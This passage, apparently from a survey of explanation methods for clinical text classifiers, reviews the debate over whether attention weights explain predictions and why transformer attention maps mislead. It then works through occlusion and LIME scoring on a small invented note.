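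This uniqueness argument partly failed in one of the clinical tasks. When the LSTM predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are reliable signs of the diagnosis, and that the prediction changes sharply if those words lose their weight. A summary without such words probably has similar scores $s_t$ throughout, so any weighting gives the same answer.

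Jain and Wallace call this case an exception and name only diabetes as an example. It was an exception only in the shuffling and search tests. They also write that attention agrees better with gradients and leave-one-out scores where a few words indicate the positive class, as in diabetes, but in their averages the correlation is lower for the positive class (with gradients, 0.38 against 0.47). The exception still matters more for clinical work than its place in the paper suggests, because coders review the codes that a classifier proposes, which are its positive decisions, and many diagnoses have a few telltale words.

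### Zeroed weights and flipped decisions

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) held attention to a lower standard. They tested whether the weights identify the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, not whether they identify the important words of the text. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the output layer to see whether the classifier's decision changed. Their data were film, restaurant and product reviews with five or ten possible ratings, and questions from an online forum sorted into ten topics.

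They began with a network whose final attention layer weights whole sentences. For each document, they compared removing the sentence with the largest weight to removing a random other one. In 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the ranking contains some information. But in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision, although most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Some of these cases don't count against attention, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

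Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the order given by attention with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. The attention order usually required fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. For every model that had an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight, much as Grad-SAM does, often worked slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

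The encoder made a large difference. The more it mixes information between words, the less a weight reflects the single word it is shown with. In recurrent networks with attention over single words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large share of the weights before the decision changed, far more than the few that a map would highlight. In networks where each vector draws only on a few neighbouring words, the decision changed much sooner. In networks without an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler model, although the two studies used different methods and datasets.

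Both studies change a trained model's attention weights by hand, and critics object to this. Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point out that the model would never produce the weights that Jain and Wallace found, so nobody would have relied on them as an explanation. The objection has less force against Serrano and Smith, who altered the weights to measure how much each vector mattered, not to offer a rival explanation.

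### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter developed this objection further. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights freely for each document. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights to preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter are not surprised that such a search succeeds. They think the fair comparison is with a complete model that itself produces different weights for all documents. They also wanted to know how much attention maps differ even without such a search, and whether attention mattered in these tasks at all.

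"Attention is not not Explanation" repeats the experiments in "Attention is not Explanation" with the same LSTM on six of the binary classification datasets, and proposes four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation. Most of its results are F1 scores, shown here for the two clinical tasks and film reviews.

| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 |
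| LSTM with uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.906 |
| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

**Uniform weights.** If an LSTM that gives every position the same weight classifies just as well, the learned weights contribute nothing that needs explaining. This was nearly true of the two news datasets, where uniform weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both from their later tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The Diabetes dataset had the largest drop of the six, 0.069, so it is one of the fairest tests of attention in the dispute.

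Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the LSTM with different seeds and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the original's. For summaries without diabetes, the copies' weights already differed widely, which makes the extreme weights found by Jain and Wallace less impressive. In a joint 2023 talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledged that large differences between seeds can also be read as evidence against attention. A hospital that retrained its classifier would get the same decisions with different highlights. Each set of highlights could still be faithful to its own model, but a reader could not treat it as a fact about the patient's record.

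**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's attention weights for each document and built them into a small network that processes each word without its context. On all four datasets, these weights helped more than the ones the small network learned for itself, which would not happen if they were arbitrary. On diabetes, the LSTM's weights raised F1 from 0.404 to 0.753. They evidently pick out words that are informative in themselves. This is good evidence that attention is not noise, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that a different model can use the highlighted words without showing that the LSTM used them.

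**A model trained to have different attention.** The last test answers Jain and Wallace on their own ground. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM, the adversary $a$, to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each document the training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b]$$

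The first term penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's, and the second rewards attention that differs. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention different. Such adversaries exist for all four remaining datasets. On diabetes, one reached an average divergence of 0.41 with no loss of F1, while an adversary trained only to copy the predictions ($\lambda = 0$) had a divergence of 0.10.

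Increasing the divergence further lowered F1 on some tasks. At a divergence of 0.65, the diabetes adversary's F1 fell to 0.690, below that of the LSTM with uniform weights. The film-review adversary reached a divergence of 0.62, near the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but much less than the document-by-document search had suggested.

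For diabetes, the averages understate how hard it is to change the attention weights without much affecting the prediction. About 80% of the test summaries lack the diabetes code, and their weights are easy to change. Wiegreffe and Pinter separated the classes and found, as Jain and Wallace had, that the weights were hardest to change on summaries with the code.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the adversaries' weights to the word-by-word model. On film reviews it scored 0.700, worse than with uniform weights. They take this to show that adversarial weights are not an equally good explanation, because they no longer pick out the informative words. But the result can also be used to support Jain and Wallace's position, since the film-review adversary classifies as accurately as the original while its attention map highlights the wrong words. Ordinary training does not produce such a model,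 but accuracy alone would not reveal one. Anemia was the exception, with the adversary's weights scoring 0.932. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the few telling words in each summary, which even the adversary still highlighted to some extent.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the logic of the uniqueness argument. They hold that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first false. For example, if a summary mentions both "type 2 diabetes" and "insulin", either phrase may be enough for the model's prediction. A map that highlights only one of them is then incomplete rather than wrong.

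Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this. They accept that several explanations may be valid, and would then want the model to highlight all of them. Jain's remaining doubt, raised in the joint talk, was whether attention shows which cause the model used when several could have produced the prediction. The search that moved the weight from "waste" to "was" suggests that some of the alternatives are not good reasons for the prediction. In terms of the formula above, the search does not distinguish between a word that is real evidence and a word whose vector has merely absorbed evidence from its neighbours.

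A map that shows only one of several sufficient reasons for a prediction is good enough for a coder, who needs one passage to confirm a code, but it can hide a shortcut. For example, a map that highlights only the diagnosis will not show that the classifier would have reached the same result from a hospital's letterhead alone. Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can even train a model so that its attention map hides what the model uses.

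### What is disputed about the facts and what about the word

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. In 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe wrote that both teams had sought faithful explanations of single predictions, that both had found alternative attention weights, and that the results depend on the dataset and the model. They concluded that attention in an LSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that there is no general answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already warned against a general verdict in their 2020 account for a wider audience, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*.

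Part of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace assumed that any explanation must be faithful, and Jain later conceded that they had not made this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed to other definitions, under which an explanation only needs to be plausible. Under such a definition, the existence of other weights does not show that attention fails as an explanation. Attention does not automatically meet the plausibility standard, though. Bibal and colleagues cite work by Mohankumar and colleagues in which LSTMs put a significant amount of attention on punctuation in several datasets.

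Another disagreement concerns causes. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the attention layer's effect from the rest of the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws almost the opposite lesson for research practice, arguing that researchers must intervene because observing weights alone cannot establish a cause. Someone who accepts both arguments can still use attention maps to form a hypothesis, but needs another method to confirm it.

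Researchers cannot settle the factual question of whether gradients or attention better ranked the words of a discharge summary, because they have no ground truth for what the model used. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

Both sides still have supporters. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention for a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It repeats the argument that a second explanation does not refute the first, and it checks the attention maps by removing the sentences with the highest weights and seeing how the predictions change. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that this check needs a comparison with other rankings, because attention rankings in their tests usually did better than random ones but worse than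 gradient-based ones.

On the sceptical side, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the uniqueness argument that a model's output does not determine its attention weights, so attention alone is not enough to explain a prediction. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes raw attention maps as unreliable causal explanations, though it notes that developers still use them widely for debugging. Both positions are compatible with the statute paper's claim that attention offers some useful explanation.

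### From recurrent networks to transformers

Nearly all the numbers above come from models that clinical developers have since replaced. Jain and Wallace used mainly LSTMs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used only LSTMs. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently. Bibal and colleagues list the studies that continued the debate up to 2022, and of the 22 that tested a particular type of model, nine included a transformer.

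The results apply most directly to label-wise attention. CAML and PLM-ICD compute a separate weighted average for each code, and each average has the form that Jain and Wallace studied, so each code's weights can be changed just as freely. Jain and Wallace's diabetes result suggests that attention maps should be hardest to change for codes with a few telltale words, while maps for codes that the model rejects may be close to arbitrary. However, nobody in the 2019 exchange tested this on a label-wise model, and a transformer encoder can mix information across words at least as thoroughly as an LSTM does.

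The evidence applies less clearly to self-attention, where the weights determine what later layers receive and not just the final average. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found attention in a recurrent classifier of single texts to act much like a gate, a set of numbers that lets some signals through and holds others back, and so to explain little. The finding did not extend to self-attention networks, whose performance dropped significantly when the researchers altered the learned weights. The weights clearly matter to such a model, but a map made from them does not necessarily highlight the words that led to the prediction.

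*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a generative language model not to use a certain word, then compared the cases in which it avoided the word with those in which it used it. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it. The attention maps looked nearly the same in both cases, and the paper describes attention as a routing signal, not a direct sign of what information the model uses.

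Jain and Wiegreffe had reached a similar view by 2023. They noted that adversarial attention weights exist for BERT too, and that a large transformer has far too many attention patterns to examine. They still considered attention important for studying how transformers work in general, but no longer very useful for explaining single predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) nevertheless calls the question contested. It observes that earlier studies tested mostly encoders on classification tasks and relied on measuring how sensitive the output was to changes in the weights. Those test conditions match clinical classifiers fairly closely, except that the models in the original experiments had a single attention layer.

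## Why attention maps mislead in transformers

A transformer's attention map can mislead even if nobody has tampered with the weights. The recurrent classifiers in the 2019 dispute used a single set of attention weights to combine the word vectors before producing an output. BERT-base computes 144 sets, adds the results to vectors that already contain other information, and processes the sums further. Each of these steps can make the weight on a word a poor guide to that word's effect on the label. Researchers found most of these failures in BERT between 2019 and 2022, and found some of them in generative language models in studies from 2025 and 2026.

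### A large weight on a small vector

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the layer's output matrix. An attention map shows $A_{ij}$ and leaves out $f(x_j)$.

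Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a comma and 0.1 on "pneumonia". If the comma's vector is (0.1, 0) and that of "pneumonia" is (0, 3), the comma contributes (0.09, 0) to the output and "pneumonia" contributes (0, 0.30). The map highlights the comma, although most of the output comes from "pneumonia". Kobayashi and colleagues correct this by scoring each token with the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. The comma scores 0.09 and "pneumonia" scores 0.30, which reverses the ranking.

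Correcting for vector length usually makes only a modest difference between two ordinary words. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the vector lengths within a BERT head typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. That spread can reverse the order of two words only if their attention weights differ by a factor of less than about 1.6. The correction is much larger for the separator, a special token that BERT's software adds at the end of each text segment. Separators with larger weights tend to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69).

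Rare words have longer vectors than common ones (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), but attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Since many medical terms are rare in general English, raw weights probably understate their contribution relative to words like "of".

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found the same pattern in the generative model Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the marker at the beginning of the text. That marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so when the head attends to the marker, its map shows one very large weight even though the head adds very little.

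### A position is not a word

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how well the vector at each position in BERT still represents the original word. They measured how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input token and expressed each response as a share of the total. In inputs averaging 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own.

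The printed word is still not arbitrary. If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have a share below 2%. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from 93% of the final vectors with a simple linear transformation. A word can therefore still be identified from its vector even when most of the vector's content comes from other tokens, mainly the nearest neighbours. "Hypertension" may be highlighted because of "severe" or "no" just before it. This matters little to a coder who reads the whole phrase, but someone checking whether the model relies on a shortcut may miss it if the word that reveals it is next to the highlighted one. Attention rollout and attention flow correct for this mixing only roughly.

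Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can often give a head the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-number values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average of 2, though the first map highlights the middle token and the second highlights the outer two. In BERT-base, each head outputs a vector of 64 numbers per token, so for a 512-token input, the output and the requirement that the weights sum to one impose at most 65 constraints on each token's 512 weights. The weights can therefore vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

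Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Effective weights don't have to sum to one, and some can be negative. They are identical to raw weights in texts shorter than 64 tokens but correlate less with them as texts get longer, so raw weights are more likely to mislead in long documents such as discharge summaries.

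The proof lets the weights take any non-negative values that sum to one, but a transformer has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues largely ignored how the length of the key vectors constrains the weights. It proposes encoder variants whose weights are easier to determine from the output, and these classify text no worse than the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a model might never produce the alternative weights found by a search, and their objection applies to this proof too. Even if the weights are unique, the mixing of content remains a problem.

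### Separators, full stops and first tokens

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator tokens. Most of their passages had 128 tokens, including two separators, so an even spread would have given the two separators together about 1/64 of the attention.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that draws disproportionate weight while carrying little information. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to a given position. Weight placed on a token with a short value vector changes the result least.

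Several observations support this account for BERT. Clark and colleagues found that the head that links direct objects to their verbs put most of its weight on the separator when the current word was not a noun. They also found that, from the fifth layer on, changing the weight on the separator barely affects BERT's output. The account also fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, and the fact that the separator's peak in the middle layers disappears in effective attention.

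Fine-tuning does not remove the pattern. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the model on seven language tasks. On some tasks, certain heads began to put more weight on nouns, direct objects or negations, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the classification token and the separator.

An attention sink can also be an ordinary word. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (2021) gives an example from a task of finding expressions of uncertainty. The sentence begins "In addition, Th2 cells have been shown to mediate" and contains no such expression, and LIME accordingly scored its words at or near zero. The attention head gave "shown" a weight of 0.67 and also highlighted the full stop, probably because its weights had to sum to one. Most readers would find the full stop an odd explanation,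 but they could mistake "shown" for a real one.

Generative models have stronger sinks, usually at the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker at the beginning. They also found that the share of heads giving this marker an average weight of at least 0.8 rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version to 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues' measurement that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

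The first position is special because each position in a generative model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can therefore attend to the first token, while attention never brings another token's content into the first token's vector. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a beginning marker, a sink still formed on the first token. A map from such a model could highlight "Admission" in every note that starts with that word.

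Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how far content spreads between positions. When the researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's vectors if the prompt lacked its beginning marker. Sinks may therefore reduce the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured, though they also make the map harder to read.

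The usual fix is to leave special tokens out of the map. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against this if attention to those tokens affects the prediction. Rescaling the remaining weights also exaggerates them. If a head puts 0.90 on the separator, 0.06 on "pneumonia" and 0.04 on "patient", dropping the separator and rescaling gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the words look like strong evidence even though the head was almost inactive.

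Whether it is safe to ignore a sink depends on what it does. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two mechanisms that look the same on a map in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. In one, the sink has a value vector near zero, and the head leaves the other positions almost unchanged. In the other, the sink's value vector has a normal length, and the head copies its content to many positions. They found both in image transformers, where, as in BERT, each position can attend to the whole input. Some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length, and removing their contribution changed the model's final vectors. Leaving these sinks out of a map would hide their influence on the output, so anyone who drops special tokens should first check the lengths of their value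 vectors.

Developers can also add a gate to the model, a learned factor that scales a head's output, so that the head can contribute nothing without needing a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduced the concentration of attention in Pythia-410M, a small language model. It also reports that the extreme vector lengths that often accompany sinks fell from a peak of 727 to 187. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that extreme activations and sinks can occur independently if the layers apply normalization at a different point.

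In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gating removed the null sinks they could detect but increased the number of sinks that distribute content. A gate near zero also cancels a head's output whatever its attention weights, and the attention map does not show this. Gating cannot help with a classifier that a hospital already uses unless someone retrains it.

### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a map shows evidence for and against a label in the same colour. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* proves that, in a transformer with one attention layer, the weights omit the sign of a token's contribution and the effect of the output layer. With a single head, the raw score is the weighted sum $\sum_t A_t s_t$ from Jain and Wallace's model, where $s_t$ is computed from the value vector of token $t$. If "clear" in "lungs clear" has a weight of 0.5 and a score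 of −2 for pneumonia, it lowers the raw score by 1, but the map shows only the 0.5. If $s_t$ is zero, the token has no direct effect, however large its weight. LIME's scores reflect both the sign and the output layer, according to the proof, which assumes long documents and no repeated words.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed or masked the token with the highest score and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They counted a violation if a token with a positive score had been lowering that confidence. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient.

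| Score | Restaurant and business reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

For reviews, the most strongly highlighted token counted against the prediction in nearly a third of cases. Multiplying attention by the gradient almost eliminated these violations. Using only the size of the gradient (third row) halved them for reviews, even though size has no sign. It must have put a different token at the top, so part of the failure comes from poor ranking. Multiplying attention by vector length did about as badly as raw attention, so correcting for small vectors does not show whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

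The text classifiers in this test were recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer, and the transformers were tested only on questions about images, so the figures for reviews and news don't apply directly to a clinical BERT. But Liu and colleagues found more violations as they added layers, so there is little reason to expect a twelve-layer encoder to do better. They also found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two common measures of faithfulness, mostly failed to detect the violations. Both measures average over many tokens, which can hide a wrong sign on the top token.

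### One map for every label

An ordinary classifier has one attention map for all its labels. If a note mentions both chest pain and a rash, the map cannot show which symptom belongs to which diagnosis. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) observed something similar in single-text classification, where words relevant to either sentiment received high weights regardless of the prediction. A generative model that writes the label as text has the same limitation, because the attention at the position just before the label is the same for every label it could write next.

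Gradient-weighted maps such as Grad-SAM's avoid this problem. Eggen and colleagues justify them mathematically with a linear approximation of how the model's score depends on the attention weights. They caution that their own scores match the model's behaviour only as far as this approximation does.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, argue that gradients alone do not remove everything unrelated to the label. In their example, a leading method that combines gradients with the model's internal vectors explained a negative verdict on "It is very slow" without giving "slow" a high score. They subtract reference vectors $r_i^{(\ell)}$, taken from a text that clearly does not belong to label $c$, before applying the gradient:

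$$s_i = \sum_{\ell} \bar{a}_i^{(\ell)}\; \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}} \cdot \left(h_i^{(\ell)} - r_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token $i$ in layer $\ell$, $\bar{a}_i^{(\ell)}$ is its average attention weight, and $f_c$ is the model's score for the label. The method uses 30 references per class and averages the best of the resulting maps. On four sets of reviews, its AOPC (the average fall in probability as top-scored words are removed) was 1.3 times that of the best competing method.

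Part of this gain may come from the selection step, because Han and colleagues keep only the maps whose top words lower the probability most when deleted, which is nearly what AOPC measures. But contrasting with other classes seems to help, since results were worst when the references came from the same class as the text.

### Content that bypasses attention

Attention weights do not show what information residual connections carry past the attention heads. Suppose the classification token gathers evidence for a hypertension label from the word "hypertension" in the eighth layer. In the twelfth and last layer, its heads may put nearly all their weight on the separator and add almost nothing. The label still depends on "hypertension", because the residual connection has carried that evidence forward, but a map of the last layer highlights the separator. Barbero and colleagues describe this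 effect in generative models, where essentially only the residual connection carries information onward when a head directs all its attention to a beginning marker whose value vector has a small norm.

The feed-forward network after attention can change or cancel the information that attention adds to a vector. One of its units might compute $\max(0, h - n)$, where $h$ measures how strongly the vector indicates hypertension and $n$ how strongly it indicates a negation. For "severe hypertension", with $h = 1$ and $n = 0$, the unit outputs 1. For "no hypertension", with both equal to 1, it outputs 0, even though the attention weight on "hypertension" could be the same in both notes.

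*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* cites work by Li and colleagues in which a transformer with uniform attention weights still learned the topics of texts almost optimally, because its other parts made up for the uninformative attention. This is relevant to clinical classification, where a single drug name may be enough to indicate the topic.

Attention rollout is only a partial fix because it accounts for residual connections but not for the feed-forward networks. The gradient of the label's score with respect to the input accounts for every path through the model, but it only measures the effect of very small changes to the input.

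### Another seed, another map

Changing the random seed can change a transformer's attention maps, as it did the LSTM's, even if every training run starts from the same pretrained encoder. The seed still determines the classification head's starting values and the order of the training documents. Many sets of weights classify about equally well, and these differences can affect which set training reaches.

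Work cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* shows that transformers can solve the same task with very different attention patterns. For a simple counting task, Cui and colleagues found one solution in which attention hardly depended on the tokens and another in which it varied strongly with their meaning. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets and found that a layer's attention could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high. Because these tasks are small and artificial, the results show that such differences are possible, but not how large they are in a clinical encoder.

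Kovaleva and colleagues compared BERT's attention before and after fine-tuning and found that the last two layers changed most on six of their seven tasks. These are also the layers that people usually display. A map from the final layer can therefore probably vary more between random seeds than a map from the first layer.

Averaging the attention maps of several trained copies of the classifier would give a more stable map, but it would describe the group rather than the one classifier in use. An auditor could instead compare the copies and attribute a highlight that appears in only one of them to that copy, not to the task.

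### What label-wise attention avoids

Label-wise attention, used in CAML and PLM-ICD, fully avoids one of these failures because each code has its own weights. It also avoids part of the bypass problem, because no residual connection skips the final weighted average. Everything the model takes from the document for a code therefore passes through that code's weights. The rest of the bypass problem remains in the encoder underneath, which still has residual connections and feed-forward networks.

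Each position's vector still mixes information from other tokens, although in PLM-ICD only from those in the same 128-token segment. The attention weights may be even less uniquely determined than in BERT. With 3,072 positions and vectors of 768 numbers, the usual base size, a code's weights can change in at least 2,303 independent directions without affecting the weighted average.

Vectors still differ in length, and a different random seed can still change the weights. Each code's weights must also sum to one, even when the document contains no evidence for that code, so attention sinks remain possible. The weights also have no sign. AttInGrad, a method from Edin and colleagues, has the same limitation because it multiplies two scores that are never negative.

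## How LIME and SHAP score words by removing them

LIME and SHAP estimate each word's score from the classifier's outputs on many masked versions of a text. Unlike an attention weight, a score can be negative, so both methods can show that a word counted against a label.

A three-word note is short enough to work through in full. Suppose a classifier reads "no chest pain" and gives the label "cardiac complaint" a probability of 0.20. Each word can be present or masked, so the note has eight versions:

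| Words left in the note | Probability of "cardiac complaint" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 |
| chest | 0.30 |
| pain | 0.40 |
| no, chest | 0.20 |
| no, pain | 0.20 |
| chest, pain | 0.90 |
| no, chest, pain | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. "Chest" and "pain" each raise the probability moderately on their own, the two together raise it to 0.90, and "no" cancels most of that increase. A word's effect depends on which other words are present, so a method that gives one number per word has to combine several effects into that number.

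*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how they remove features, which output they explain, and how they summarize the changes. In this example the eight probabilities are fixed, so the methods can differ only in how they summarize them.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one word at a time from the full note. Removing "no" raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.90, so "no" scores −0.70. Removing either "chest" or "pain" leaves the probability at 0.20, so both words score 0.

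These scores correctly measure the effect of removing one word. A reader could still wrongly conclude from the two zeros that mentions of chest pain don't affect the classifier's output. Both scores are zero because "no" is still in the note and suppresses the effect of the remaining words.

Redundant evidence causes the same problem. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) points out that if two parts of the input play the same role and either is enough for the prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero. Discharge summaries often mention a diagnosis several times, so this will happen regularly in medical coding.

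The opposite method starts from an empty note and adds one word. It scores "no" at 0, "chest" at 0.20 and "pain" at 0.30, so it misses the negation. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists both methods as ways to summarize a word's influence, alongside the additive models and Shapley values that LIME and SHAP use. LIME and SHAP also include versions of the note between the empty one and the full one.

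### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They assume that even a complicated classifier may behave almost linearly on texts close to the one being explained. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the text with some words removed, and uses its coefficients as the word scores. In their opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

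For a text $x$ with $d$ distinct words, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random number of words to remove, then choose that many words at random and remove them. Record the copy as a vector $z'$ with a 1 for each word that is still present and a 0 for each that is not.
2. Run the classifier on the copy $z$ and record the probability $f(z)$ of the label.
3. Give the copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is larger the more it resembles the original.
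4. After many repetitions (5,000 by default), select at most $K$ words and fit a weighted linear model $g$ to the recorded probabilities.
5. Report the coefficients of $g$ as the scores.

The linear model minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the linear model, with more weight on copies close to the original. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. The second term, $\Omega$, limits the explanation to $K$ words, since it is zero for up to $K$ words and infinite for more. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model on those words alone.

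*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) examines the settings of LIME's text software. The weight of a copy depends only on the share of words removed. At the default width, it is 0.98 for a copy that lacks a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one that lacks half, and 0.02 for one that lacks nine tenths. The software also removes every occurrence of a chosen word at once. If "no" appears thirty times in a discharge summary, all thirty share one score unless the user sets the software to treat each occurrence separately.

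A summary with eleven codes needs eleven linear models, but they can all use the same masked copies if the classifier returns every code's probability in one run.

Three words give only eight versions, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. If the kernel is very wide, distance no longer matters and each version counts equally. A word's coefficient is then the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "no" this is 0.175 − 0.425 = −0.25, for "chest" it is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and for "pain" it is 0.425 − 0.175 = 0.25. With $K = 2$, LIME would drop "chest" because its coefficient is closest to zero.

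LIME's own sampling draws some versions more often than others. It first draws the number of words to remove, so about a third of the copies of a three-word note are empty and almost none are the complete note. With a very wide kernel, the scores become −0.15, 0.30 and 0.35. The default kernel gives the empty copies almost no weight, and the scores become about −0.23, 0.35 and 0.38. The signs are the same in all three cases, but the score for "no" is the joint-largest in magnitude when the versions count equally and the smallest under LIME's sampling with either kernel.

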